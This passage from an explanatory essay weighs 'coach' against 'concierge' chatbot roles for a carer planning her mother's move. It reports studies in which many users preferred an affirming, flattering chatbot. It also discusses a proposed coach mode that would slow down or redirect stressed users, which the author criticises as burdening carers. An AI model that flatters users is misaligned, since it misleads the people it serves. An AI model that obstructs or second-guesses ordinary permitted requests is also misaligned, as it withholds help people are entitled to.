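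They also suggest the mode should notice signs such as growing distress, lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and respond by slowing down or asking whether the user wants a different role. Someone who cares for a parent with dementia may show all these signs every week because the work is hard. If the coach treats them as symptoms of unhealthy use, it will bother the people with the least time to spare.

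If the daughter can change from coach to concierge with one click, the coach cannot stop her from sending a message at midnight that she will regret in the morning, but preventing her from switching would make the mode paternalistic. For most decisions it is better to let her switch, because she knows more about her family than the model does. It is not paternalistic for the model to decline to claim that her mother has agreed to a move, because that protects the mother rather than the daughter.

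### Will people choose the easiest role?

In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Whichever chatbot people chose, they were about equally likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

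Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that giving users a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough. But the experiment gives some support to an optional mode, because 45.4% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots. Participants also chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, without knowing what any of them was for. The daughter might choose differently if she decided on a calm morning, as people do when they book an exercise class because they expect to lack the will later.

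The people who choose a coach may not be the ones who need it most, however, so a developer could learn little about whether coaching works by comparing them with concierge users. The three-week study avoided this problem by assigning versions at random. It found no difference in emotional well-being between people who used the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots. A longer study might find one, but for now the harms of flattery are a stronger argument for a coach than the evidence that being challenged improves people's lives.

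Choosing the concierge isn't necessarily a mistake, either. It can carry out a request without praising it, and some carers need just that.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers already publish documents about how their models should treat users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to guide a model, giving it clear rules or cultivating good judgement. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, reportedly names human agency and care among five values.

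These aims fit the daughter's case, but they can conflict. Respecting her agency seems to mean writing the message she asked for, while caring may mean asking whether her mother knows. Adding one line to the message, as in the earlier example, would serve both aims, but some requests don't allow that kind of compromise.

In earlier research, Anthropic gave 12 leading models from several companies scenarios that forced them to trade one value against another. The models often behaved differently, and the researchers suggest that unresolved conflicts between principles send mixed signals during training. A document's principles may also reflect the culture of the people who wrote them. Pourdavood (2026) investigated this concern in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* by giving Claude questions from the World Values Survey.

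### Do stated principles produce stable behaviour?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared the values that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 expressed in 309,815 real conversations about subjective tasks, divided equally among the models and among 20 languages. A Claude model recorded which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them in four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

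The models differed slightly but consistently. On the first scale, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas and comforted them, while Opus 4.7 more often challenged assumptions and mentioned risks unprompted. A daughter who switches models may therefore shift slightly from one role towards another without knowing she has made that choice.

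Claude's responses also varied by language, expressing the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The same might happen to two sisters who wrote about their mother in different languages.

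Some of this variation may be desirable, because polite advice sounds different in different languages. The constitution doesn't specify how values should vary between languages, and Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the variation or how much of it users want. It would be more worrying if the substance of the advice changed. The study doesn't test for that, since a warm answer and a rigorous one can both recommend residential care.

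The four scales are also a very rough summary. The Decoder notes that they capture only about 15% of the variation left after the statistical controls, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models studied, assigned the labels. The results therefore show that one company's published principles leave room for noticeable differences in manner, but not whether those differences affect anyone's decisions. A developer could test this by asking the same care questions in several languages, comparing the recommendations, and then following up with the people who received them.
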